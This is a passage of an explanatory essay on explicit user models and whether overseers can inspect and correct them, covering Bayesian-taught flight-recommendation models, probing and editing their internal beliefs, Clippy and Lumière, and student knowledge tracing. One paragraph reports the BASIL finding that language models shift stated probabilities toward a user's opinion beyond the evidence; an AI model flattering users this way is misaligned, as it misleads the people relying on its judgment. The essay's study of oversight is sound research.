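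The prompt printed for this step asks a language model to choose the single best of 17 actions, given the client's current stage and some notes on how she tends to talk and how past actions affected her. The instructions are to consider what the model still needs to learn and what would move the client forward, and to avoid repetition. The prompt does not include the sum, so an overseer who recomputed $G(a)$ would be checking a calculation that the language model may never have made. The prompt also has a place for the stage but not for its probability, so a stage may look the same whether PUMA rates it as certain or as barely more likely than the others.

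The belief does seem to help. In tests with Qwen3-8B, 75.9% of PUMA's simulated clients reached the final stage, compared with 62.1% when Luo and colleagues removed the belief and 52% for the best rival counsellor. The percentages fit a group of 29 clients, so four fewer clients reached the final stage without the belief. Some of PUMA's lead over the rivals may also come from being told not to repeat itself, since in the paper's detailed example the rivals kept asking the same question for many turns.

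These totals don't show whether any particular reply followed the belief. To test this, an overseer could take a recorded conversation, change only the stage in the prompt, and see whether the chosen action changed. She would then need to repeat the test for the reply, because the language model writes it in a separate step, from a prompt that includes the recent conversation and some stored memories.

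*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports a test similar to this one, in which an assistant recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred. The user never states her preferences. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and the user weights each feature at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. That makes 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

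There are so few possibilities that a program called the Bayesian Assistant can do the inference exactly. Suppose flight A scores 0.2 for price and 0.9 for duration, flight B scores 0.8 and 0.1, and they are otherwise the same. A user with weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration gives A a total of −0.65 and B a total of −0.85, so she picks A. She would pick B if the two weights were swapped. When a user picks A, the program rules out the swapped weights and every other set of weights that would have led to a different choice. It then recommends the flight that scores best on the average of the remaining sets. After five rounds, its recommendations for new flights are right about 81% of the time.

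Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, chose the right flight out of three 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. When Qiu and colleagues added the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences to its prompt, in words, its accuracy rose only to 38%. They also asked the model to rate the user's preferences and worked out the best flight from its ratings. Adding the estimate raised accuracy on this test from 48% to 62%, so the model had picked up some of the information in the estimate but hardly used it when choosing a flight itself.

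Qiu and colleagues note that a different wording might have worked better, and current models would probably make much better use of such advice. The test is still worth copying. The prompt contained an accurate estimate and the model could partly repeat it, but an overseer who looked only at the prompt or the repeated ratings would have misunderstood how the model chose flights.

### Training a network on the program's guesses

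The researchers had more success using the Bayesian Assistant as a teacher. They generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users and trained language models to imitate the program's recommendations, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained other copies on the flights the users actually preferred. The table shows how often each version was right after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on users' true choices | Trained on the program's guesses |
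|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A network does better when trained on the program's guesses, which are often wrong, than on the user's true choices. A likely reason is that early in a conversation, hundreds of the possible users still fit the evidence, and the true choice depends on preferences that the conversation hasn't revealed. The program's guess depends only on what the user has done so far, so a network can learn the rule behind it.

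The skill carried over to tasks that the program couldn't do. In a shopping task with real products, where the possible preferences are hard to list in full, Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%, compared with 84% for a copy trained on shopping. With 500 people acting as users, the trained models improved from round to round, whereas the originals started well but didn't improve. The originals probably did well at first because most people want similar things. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes such models falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

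The finished network, however, contains no list of 624 users and no prior for an overseer to inspect. She could run the Bayesian Assistant alongside it and read the program's estimate, but correcting that estimate would not change the network's recommendations. To change the network's assumptions, the developer would have to change the program, generate new conversations and train again. Training took about an hour for each of these small models on four powerful graphics processors, but repeating the process would be a slow way to deal with one user's complaint.

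The program can also be wrong. It rules out any preferences that conflict with a choice, so a single careless click can permanently eliminate the user's true preferences. People's choices often didn't match the preferences they had stated, and Qiu and colleagues report that the trained networks handled this better than the program used to train them. An overseer who treated every disagreement with the program as a fault in the network would sometimes mistake the program's error for the network's.

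The overseer could instead ask the network about the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues asked questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", then checked whether the network recommended the flight that its answers implied.

| Model | Stated beliefs match its choice, before training | Same, after training on the program's guesses | Accuracy of its choices after training | Accuracy of its stated beliefs after training |
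|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 81% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 35% | 68% | 36% |

Qwen learned to choose flights fairly well, but its statements about the user's preferences were almost useless. People playing the assistant weren't very consistent either, at 42%. Gemma showed the opposite pattern when Qiu and colleagues trained it only to state the program's estimate. Its statements led to the right flight 79% of the time, but its own choices were right only 55% of the time. Training it both to state the estimate and to choose flights gave 79% for statements and 78% for choices.

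If a developer adds a readable estimate to an existing assistant, training it to report the user's intent accurately may improve the report much more than the conduct. Even when both are good, they may agree only because they were learned from the same source. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a study of flattery in language models, avoids this problem by treating the probabilities a model states as commitments in its behaviour, without assuming that they match anything inside it. It also found that these probabilities shift towards the user's opinion by more than the evidence justifies. A user who asks the assistant what it thinks she wants should therefore avoid suggesting an answer.

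### Four requirements for a network that acts on its beliefs

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the trained flight models. They set four requirements, each harder to meet than the last: the network should act like the Bayesian program, represent the beliefs the program would have, use those beliefs when it recommends a flight, and turn them into a choice correctly. The table gives their results for Gemma.

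| Requirement | Measure | Trained on the program's guesses | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Recommendations that match the program's | 84% | 69% |
| Representing | Gap between decoded and correct beliefs (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Using | Balanced accuracy after an edit to the beliefs (0.5 means no change) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turning into choices | Extra matches when the program's formula uses the decoded beliefs | 2 points | 9 points |

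The 84% is how often the network agreed with the program, not with the user. An overseer who used the program to predict the network's recommendations would be wrong about one in six times. Most of the mismatches occurred when the program ranked no option clearly first, and in those cases the network usually favoured the program's second choice.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode from each network a probability for each of the five possible weights on each feature. A probe that always rated the five equally likely would have a gap of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. From about the middle layers onwards, the gap was much smaller than this for both trained networks, but not for the untrained one. On this evidence alone, both trained networks would seem to encode usable beliefs about the user, with one slightly less accurate than the other.

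The editing test distinguished between them. For each feature, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a strong preference, such as one for long flights. They then blended this average into the network's activations during a different conversation, as if the user had shown that preference there. The Bayesian program can compute which recommendations should then change and which should stay the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of the network's success rates on these two groups, so a network whose recommendations never change scores 0 on the first group, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall.

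The network trained on the program's guesses scored 0.77, while the other scored 0.52. Editing the second network's beliefs therefore had almost no useful effect, even though a probe could read them. Blending in random numbers of the same size barely changed any recommendations, so the effect of the edits didn't come from disturbance alone.

To test the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded the beliefs from each network and used the program's formula to choose a flight based on them. For the network trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the program from 84% to 86%, so its recommendations already reflected nearly all the information the probes could find. For the other network, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

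The weaker network also had worse estimates of the user. With the better network's estimates, its score on the editing test rose from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of the better network's 0.77. With the weaker network's estimates, the better network's score fell to 0.61. The two networks therefore differed both in their estimates of the user and in how they used them.

### Why a belief that can be read may not drive the choice

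A very small network can show how this happens. Suppose the office assistant has two internal numbers, and both become 1 when the user deletes a paragraph. A probe reads the first number and reports that the user wants a shorter text, while the part of the network that chooses the edit uses only the second. In every ordinary session, the probe predicts the edit perfectly, because the deletion sets both numbers. But if an overseer changes only the first number to 0, the probe reports that the user no longer wants a shorter text, and the assistant still shortens it.

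In the better flight network, probes could likewise read the belief in the upper layers, where edits did no better than chance. Edits worked best from around layer 15 to layer 22. The network had probably already used the belief by the upper layers, so changing it there came too late. An overseer who picked a layer only because her probe scored well there could end up monitoring a copy of the belief that the network no longer uses.

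But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that changing the belief at one layer and one point in the text had no effect even in the better network. They had to change it across eight layers and more than 30 tokens, settings they chose to suit that network. The other network may use its beliefs in places they didn't edit.

Editing the beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama than in Gemma, and almost none in Qwen. Qwen's stated preferences were nearly useless, but when the program's formula used beliefs decoded from Qwen, the resulting choice matched the program's 80% of the time. An overseer who read those beliefs with a probe would therefore have thought she could see what Qwen was acting on, even though editing them barely changed its recommendations.

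### Correcting a network's belief

In principle, the same edits would let an overseer correct the assistant without retraining it, but they are much less precise than changing a line in a program. Each edit pushes a preference to an extreme, so the overseer could set the network to treat the user as strongly preferring cheap flights, but could not lower the probability from 70% to 60%. In a trial with one feature, the network made 82% of the changes it should have made, but it also changed 15% of the recommendations that should have stayed the same.

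The network may have no single stored estimate to correct. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some connections between parts of the conversation to see how the network combined the evidence. When it could only pass a running belief from one round to the next, its agreement with the program fell from 84% to 56%. When it could look back at all the earlier choices at once, agreement fell only to 68%. The network seems closer to reweighing the whole history for each flight recommendation than to updating a running belief. If so, the evidence behind a mistaken belief can still affect the next recommendation after someone edits the belief.

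All these tests depend on the Bayesian program to determine which recommendations should change, and no such program covers everything people ask of an office assistant. To test an office assistant, an overseer would have to use cases where the right response is obvious. For example, she could change the assistant's estimate of the user's goal to only removing the reviewers' comments, and then check whether the assistant still rewrites the introduction.

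## What happened when explicit user models were put into products?

The office assistant in these examples has a real predecessor in the Office Assistant, an animated character that Microsoft released with Office 97 in January 1997 to offer users help. By default it was a paperclip, soon known as Clippy. It drew partly on Lumière, a research project that used probabilities to infer what Office users were trying to do. Tutoring software has used explicit models of its users for decades, and some newer assistants keep notes about their users in ordinary text.

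### Watching people use Excel

In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) distinguish a user's goal from her needs. Her goal is the task she is working on, and her needs are the information or automated steps that would help her finish it with less effort. Their model links both to her skill, her recent actions, the state of the document and the words of any question she types. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a probability table for each, and a programmer could also write it as a probabilistic program.

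To find out which clues to use, they worked with psychologists at Microsoft's usability laboratory. People of varying skill did tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. The "system" was an expert in another room who typed advice while watching the screen, without knowing what the tasks were.

The experts could work out what people were doing, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice was harmful. People took it seriously and tried the feature it mentioned. The expert then saw them using that feature, concluded that their guess had been right, and sent more advice of the same kind.

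An assistant that infers intent could get into the same loop. CLIPS doesn't count the robot's own moves as evidence, but here the misleading evidence is the user's behaviour, which the assistant has influenced. If the office assistant suggests shortening the report and the user deletes a paragraph to see what happens, a program that ignores the effect of the suggestion will treat the deletion as confirmation that the user wants a shorter report.

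Horvitz and colleagues identified several classes of clue from the studies, such as searching through menus, pausing suddenly, undoing a recent action and taking more steps than necessary. To detect these, they needed a special version of Excel that reported mouse and keyboard events, and a small language for defining patterns like "menu surfing". Each definition contained an assumption, such as how many seconds of inactivity count as a pause. Experts supplied probabilities and estimated how quickly each clue should lose relevance as the user kept working.

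The model also estimated whether the user would welcome help at that moment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of users would, and that they are three times as likely as the others to pause suddenly. A pause then raises the probability to 25%. If they are also ten times as likely to search through several menus, the two clues together raise it to 77%. The prototype offered unrequested help only when this probability passed a threshold, which the user could change with a slider in the help window. With the threshold at 80%, the window would not appear in this example. When it did appear and the user ignored it, it disappeared with a short apology.

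The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. It listed the likely problems in order of probability, and a monitoring display showed the probabilities as bars, so anyone watching could see them change.

### What reached the Office Assistant

Microsoft shipped a much reduced version, as the comparison shows.

| Feature | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
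| Goals considered | About 40 | Up to thousands in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | A stored profile | Not considered |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted without it |
| Unrequested help | When a probability passed the user's threshold | When a fixed rule applied |

The last row comes from *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work. The Bayesian model responded only when the user asked for help, while a simple set of rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that this plan worried the researchers because they expected it to distract people.

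Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gives the product team's side in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his online history *Hardcore Software*. He thinks the main mistake was the letter prompt. When someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the paperclip appeared with a message saying they seemed to be writing a letter. He also writes that the artificial intelligence approach "proved inadequate at the time", because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He was hurt when a researcher later told *The Economist* that the Office Assistant had failed because Office used too little of the technology.

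The letter prompt fits Horvitz's description of fixed rules. If one letter-writer in 20 wants help, such a rule interrupts 19 people for each one it might help. Users could change the Assistant's settings or turn it off, but no setting could limit the prompt to cases where they were more likely to want help, because the prompt wasn't based on a probability. The prompt that made Clippy notorious is therefore weak evidence against the Bayesian model.

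Sinofsky's complaint about the number of commands is harder to assess because Horvitz and colleagues don't report how often even the prototype identified the right need. The shipped model had to distinguish far more goals with less evidence, so it could have been inadequate even if the prototype was good.

The parts of the Assistant that waited for a request seem to have worked better. In an earlier post, *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky describes a user who clicks Print, cancels and clicks Print again. If she then clicks on the character, it should suggest help with printing. He also recalls that when someone asked how to send Christmas cards to all her contacts, the Assistant directed her to mail merge, a feature whose name she might never have guessed.

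People also disliked the paperclip for reasons that had little to do with inference. Swartz's thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that a character's label, appearance and manners all influenced how people responded to it. Microsoft (2001) turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, saying the software had become easy enough to use without it. Neither Swartz's finding nor Microsoft's decision required establishing whether the Assistant's estimates of user intent were any good.

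### Four numbers for each skill

Tutoring programs estimate something narrower than intent, namely whether a student has mastered a skill such as adding fractions. The standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), comes from Albert Corbett and John Anderson. It treats each skill as either mastered or not, and describes it with four probabilities:

- that the student had mastered it before the first exercise
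- that a student who hasn't mastered it does so after an exercise (learning)
- that a student who hasn't mastered it still answers correctly (a guess)
- that a student who has mastered it answers wrongly (a slip).

Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the update in two steps. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule revises the probability of mastery, $P(L)$, using the slip probability $S$ and the guess probability $G$:

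$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)(1-S)}{P(L)(1-S) + (1-P(L))\,G}$$

Then the program allows for the chance $T$ that the student has just learned the skill:

$$P(L_{\text{next}}) = P(L \mid \text{correct}) + \big(1-P(L \mid \text{correct})\big)\,T$$

Suppose mastery starts at 40%, with a slip probability of 10%, a guess probability of 20% and a learning probability of 15%. A correct answer gives:

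$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.75 \qquad 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.79$$

A wrong answer would have lowered mastery to 22%. If the student answers the next exercise correctly too, mastery reaches 95%, and a tutor with a 95% threshold would move on to another skill. A teacher might object that a guess probability of 20% is too low, since the exercises are multiple choice with only three options. With a guess probability of 30%, two correct answers bring mastery to 90%, so the student gets more practice. An overseer could make the same kind of correction to the report program.

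### The contest with a neural network

In 2015, Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which trains a neural network to predict each student's next answer from all the previous ones. It seemed to outclass BKT. On a large set of school mathematics exercises called Assistments, they reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT and 0.67 for BKT. (This is the measure used earlier for predicting a model's refusals, and guessing scores 0.5.)

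*How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) looked for the source of this advantage. For 50 skills, BKT has 200 adjustable parameters and DKT has about 250,000, so DKT could have discovered something profound about learning. But nearly a third of the gap appeared to come from scoring the two models differently. Pooling the answers to all exercises gives a model credit for capturing differences in difficulty between skills, while averaging separate scores for each skill doesn't. With pooled scoring, BKT reached 0.73.

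Adding forgetting to BKT closed about half of its original gap with DKT. Standard BKT assumes that a mastered skill stays mastered, so it gives too little weight to a recent run of mistakes. Two other changes let the model account for differences in students' general ability and infer from the data which exercises belong to the same skill. The table compares DKT with a version of BKT that includes all three changes.

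| Data | Extended BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| Assistments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the improved readable model and DKT performed about equally well. Khajah and colleagues had used DKT's success to help identify what the readable model lacked, much as Binz and colleagues later used Centaur to fix a formula about expert ratings. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that this took expertise and a separate fix for each weakness, whereas DKT needed almost no analysis of the subject matter.

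Neither neural models nor simpler ones have proved clearly better since. According to *Module 4*, a set of course notes on DKT, most of the hundreds of later neural variants brought tiny gains, though together they seem to have made some real progress. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* describes simpler, more readable regression models that beat DKT on every dataset tested, usually with far fewer parameters.

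General-purpose language models have done worse at predicting students' answers. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026), small neural networks built for knowledge tracing predicted 72% to 73% of answers correctly, while four language models without special training scored 34% to 67%. A baseline that ignored the individual student scored 66.5%. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), four larger open models scored 52% to 56%, when always predicting that the student would answer correctly would have scored 51%. Neither comparison included a frontier model from late 2026, and the first left out BKT, so they don't show that an explicit model would beat the best current assistants. They do suggest that developers shouldn't assume a fluent tutor accurately tracks what its student knows.

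### Why tutors kept the explicit model

Pradhan and colleagues still count Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) among the most widely used student models, and say a main reason is that it is easy to interpret. Researchers, at least, have interpreted its fitted numbers. In a 2008 study, Joseph Beck and colleagues used them to examine help in a reading tutor, and found that help both increased learning and changed how often students guessed right. A model that only predicted the next answer couldn't have separated the two effects so easily.

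Different values for BKT's four numbers can fit the same answers equally well. A student who keeps succeeding may have mastered the skill early, or the exercises may be easy to guess. Pradhan and colleagues therefore wrote their version of BKT in Stan, a probabilistic programming language, which lets researchers put priors on the four numbers and see how uncertain each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann's warning about inferring preferences from behaviour applies here in a milder form, since the data alone may not determine the explanation.

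User models are much easier to test in tutoring software than in office assistants. Every exercise has a right answer, so the software can soon check its prediction against the student's response. Students can also take a test outside the software, and *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) cites extensive evidence that estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) predict the results of such tests. There is no comparable check on an office assistant's guess about what a user meant by "clean this up".

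Explicit user models may be becoming less common in new products. *DeepTutor* (2026) describes a shift towards tutors based on language models, which cover more subjects and converse more flexibly but often put less emphasis on an inspectable learner model. The older tutors needed a lot of manual work for each subject, as CLIPS does for each kind of puzzle. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) argues that BKT and similar models still matter because they keep assumptions about learning explicit.

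### Showing students the estimate

Some tutoring systems have an open learner model, which shows students the system's estimate of them. *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies and groups the designs by what students can do. Most often, students can only view the estimate, for example as a progress bar for each topic. Some systems let them state how confident they are and negotiate over the estimate, and others let them edit it or add their own goals. The most elaborate systems use the estimate to recommend what to study next.

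The studies generally reported better engagement, motivation or self-assessment. But the reviewers didn't combine the results statistically, and most of the studies used mixed methods or lacked random assignment. The review also covered only systems that included teaching techniques such as goal-setting, so some of the benefit may come from those techniques rather than from seeing the estimate.

Results from classroom experiments were more modest. In two experiments on solving equations, with 302 seventh- and eighth-grade students in total, researchers varied whether students could see and reflect on the tutor's estimate of their skills. In the first, smaller experiment, students who could see the estimate learned more. In the second, seeing it made no overall difference, but it helped students who also shared control over which problems to do next. The display seems to have been most useful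 when students could use it to make a decision.

These trials measured whether seeing the estimate helps students learn. An overseer would also want to know whether students notice when the estimate is wrong. Students are poorly placed to judge that, because someone who doesn't understand fractions may sincerely believe she does. Robles Mucho and colleagues warn that editable models need guidance for this reason. When a student says "I know this", a tutor can reasonably give her another exercise. But the user of an office assistant usually knows what she wants, so she should be able to overrule an estimate of her intent without having to prove it wrong.

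### Notes in ordinary language

Some current assistants, such as ChatGPT, store short notes about their users, which the users can read and delete. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a research prototype that goes much further. It uses large AI models to turn whatever it can observe, such as screenshots, into statements about what the user does, knows, believes and prefers, each with a confidence score. From messages with a friend, for example, it can infer that the user is preparing for a wedding. An assistant called GUMBO uses these statements to find things it could do for the user, and carries some of them out.

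For the user with the report, a system like this might hold three statements (invented here):

- She prefers short reports (80%).
- She dislikes having her sentences rewritten (70%).
- She is preparing this report for a client (90%).

She can read these in seconds and delete any that are wrong. The list can also include things no programmer would have thought of, such as the client's dislike of bullet points. The five-line program does worse on both counts, because its user would have to understand code and someone had to list its goals in advance.

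The notes have no rule that connects them to her behaviour, so an overseer cannot check by calculation whether they were updated correctly. In the BKT example, a mastery estimate of 79% implies a 75% chance that the next answer will be correct, and a right or wrong answer then changes the estimate by a definite amount. A score of 80% for "prefers short reports" could mean that she wants four out of five reports shortened, or that there is a four-in-five chance that she wants all of them short. If she restores a paragraph that the assistant cut, the language model that writes the notes could lower the score to 70% or to 20%, or leave it unchanged and add that she sometimes likes detail.

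She could still test whether the scores are calibrated by asking users whether statements like "she is preparing this report for a client" are true. This works less well for vague statements about preferences, which a user may be unable to mark as true or false. The scores also may not show when two statements rest on the same evidence. For example, "prefers short reports" and "often cuts introductions" could both come from one afternoon's editing.

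The notes also don't determine what the assistant does. When the user types "clean this up", the first statement is a reason to cut text and the second is a reason to leave it alone, and the notes don't specify how a language model should weigh them. As the flight experiments showed, a model can have an accurate estimate in its prompt and hardly use it. The overseer could delete "prefers short reports", repeat the request and see whether the assistant stops cutting. If it doesn't, it may have ignored the change or inferred the same preference again from the other notes or the conversation. In the five-line program, the user can rule out shortening by setting its prior to zero, whatever she deletes afterwards.
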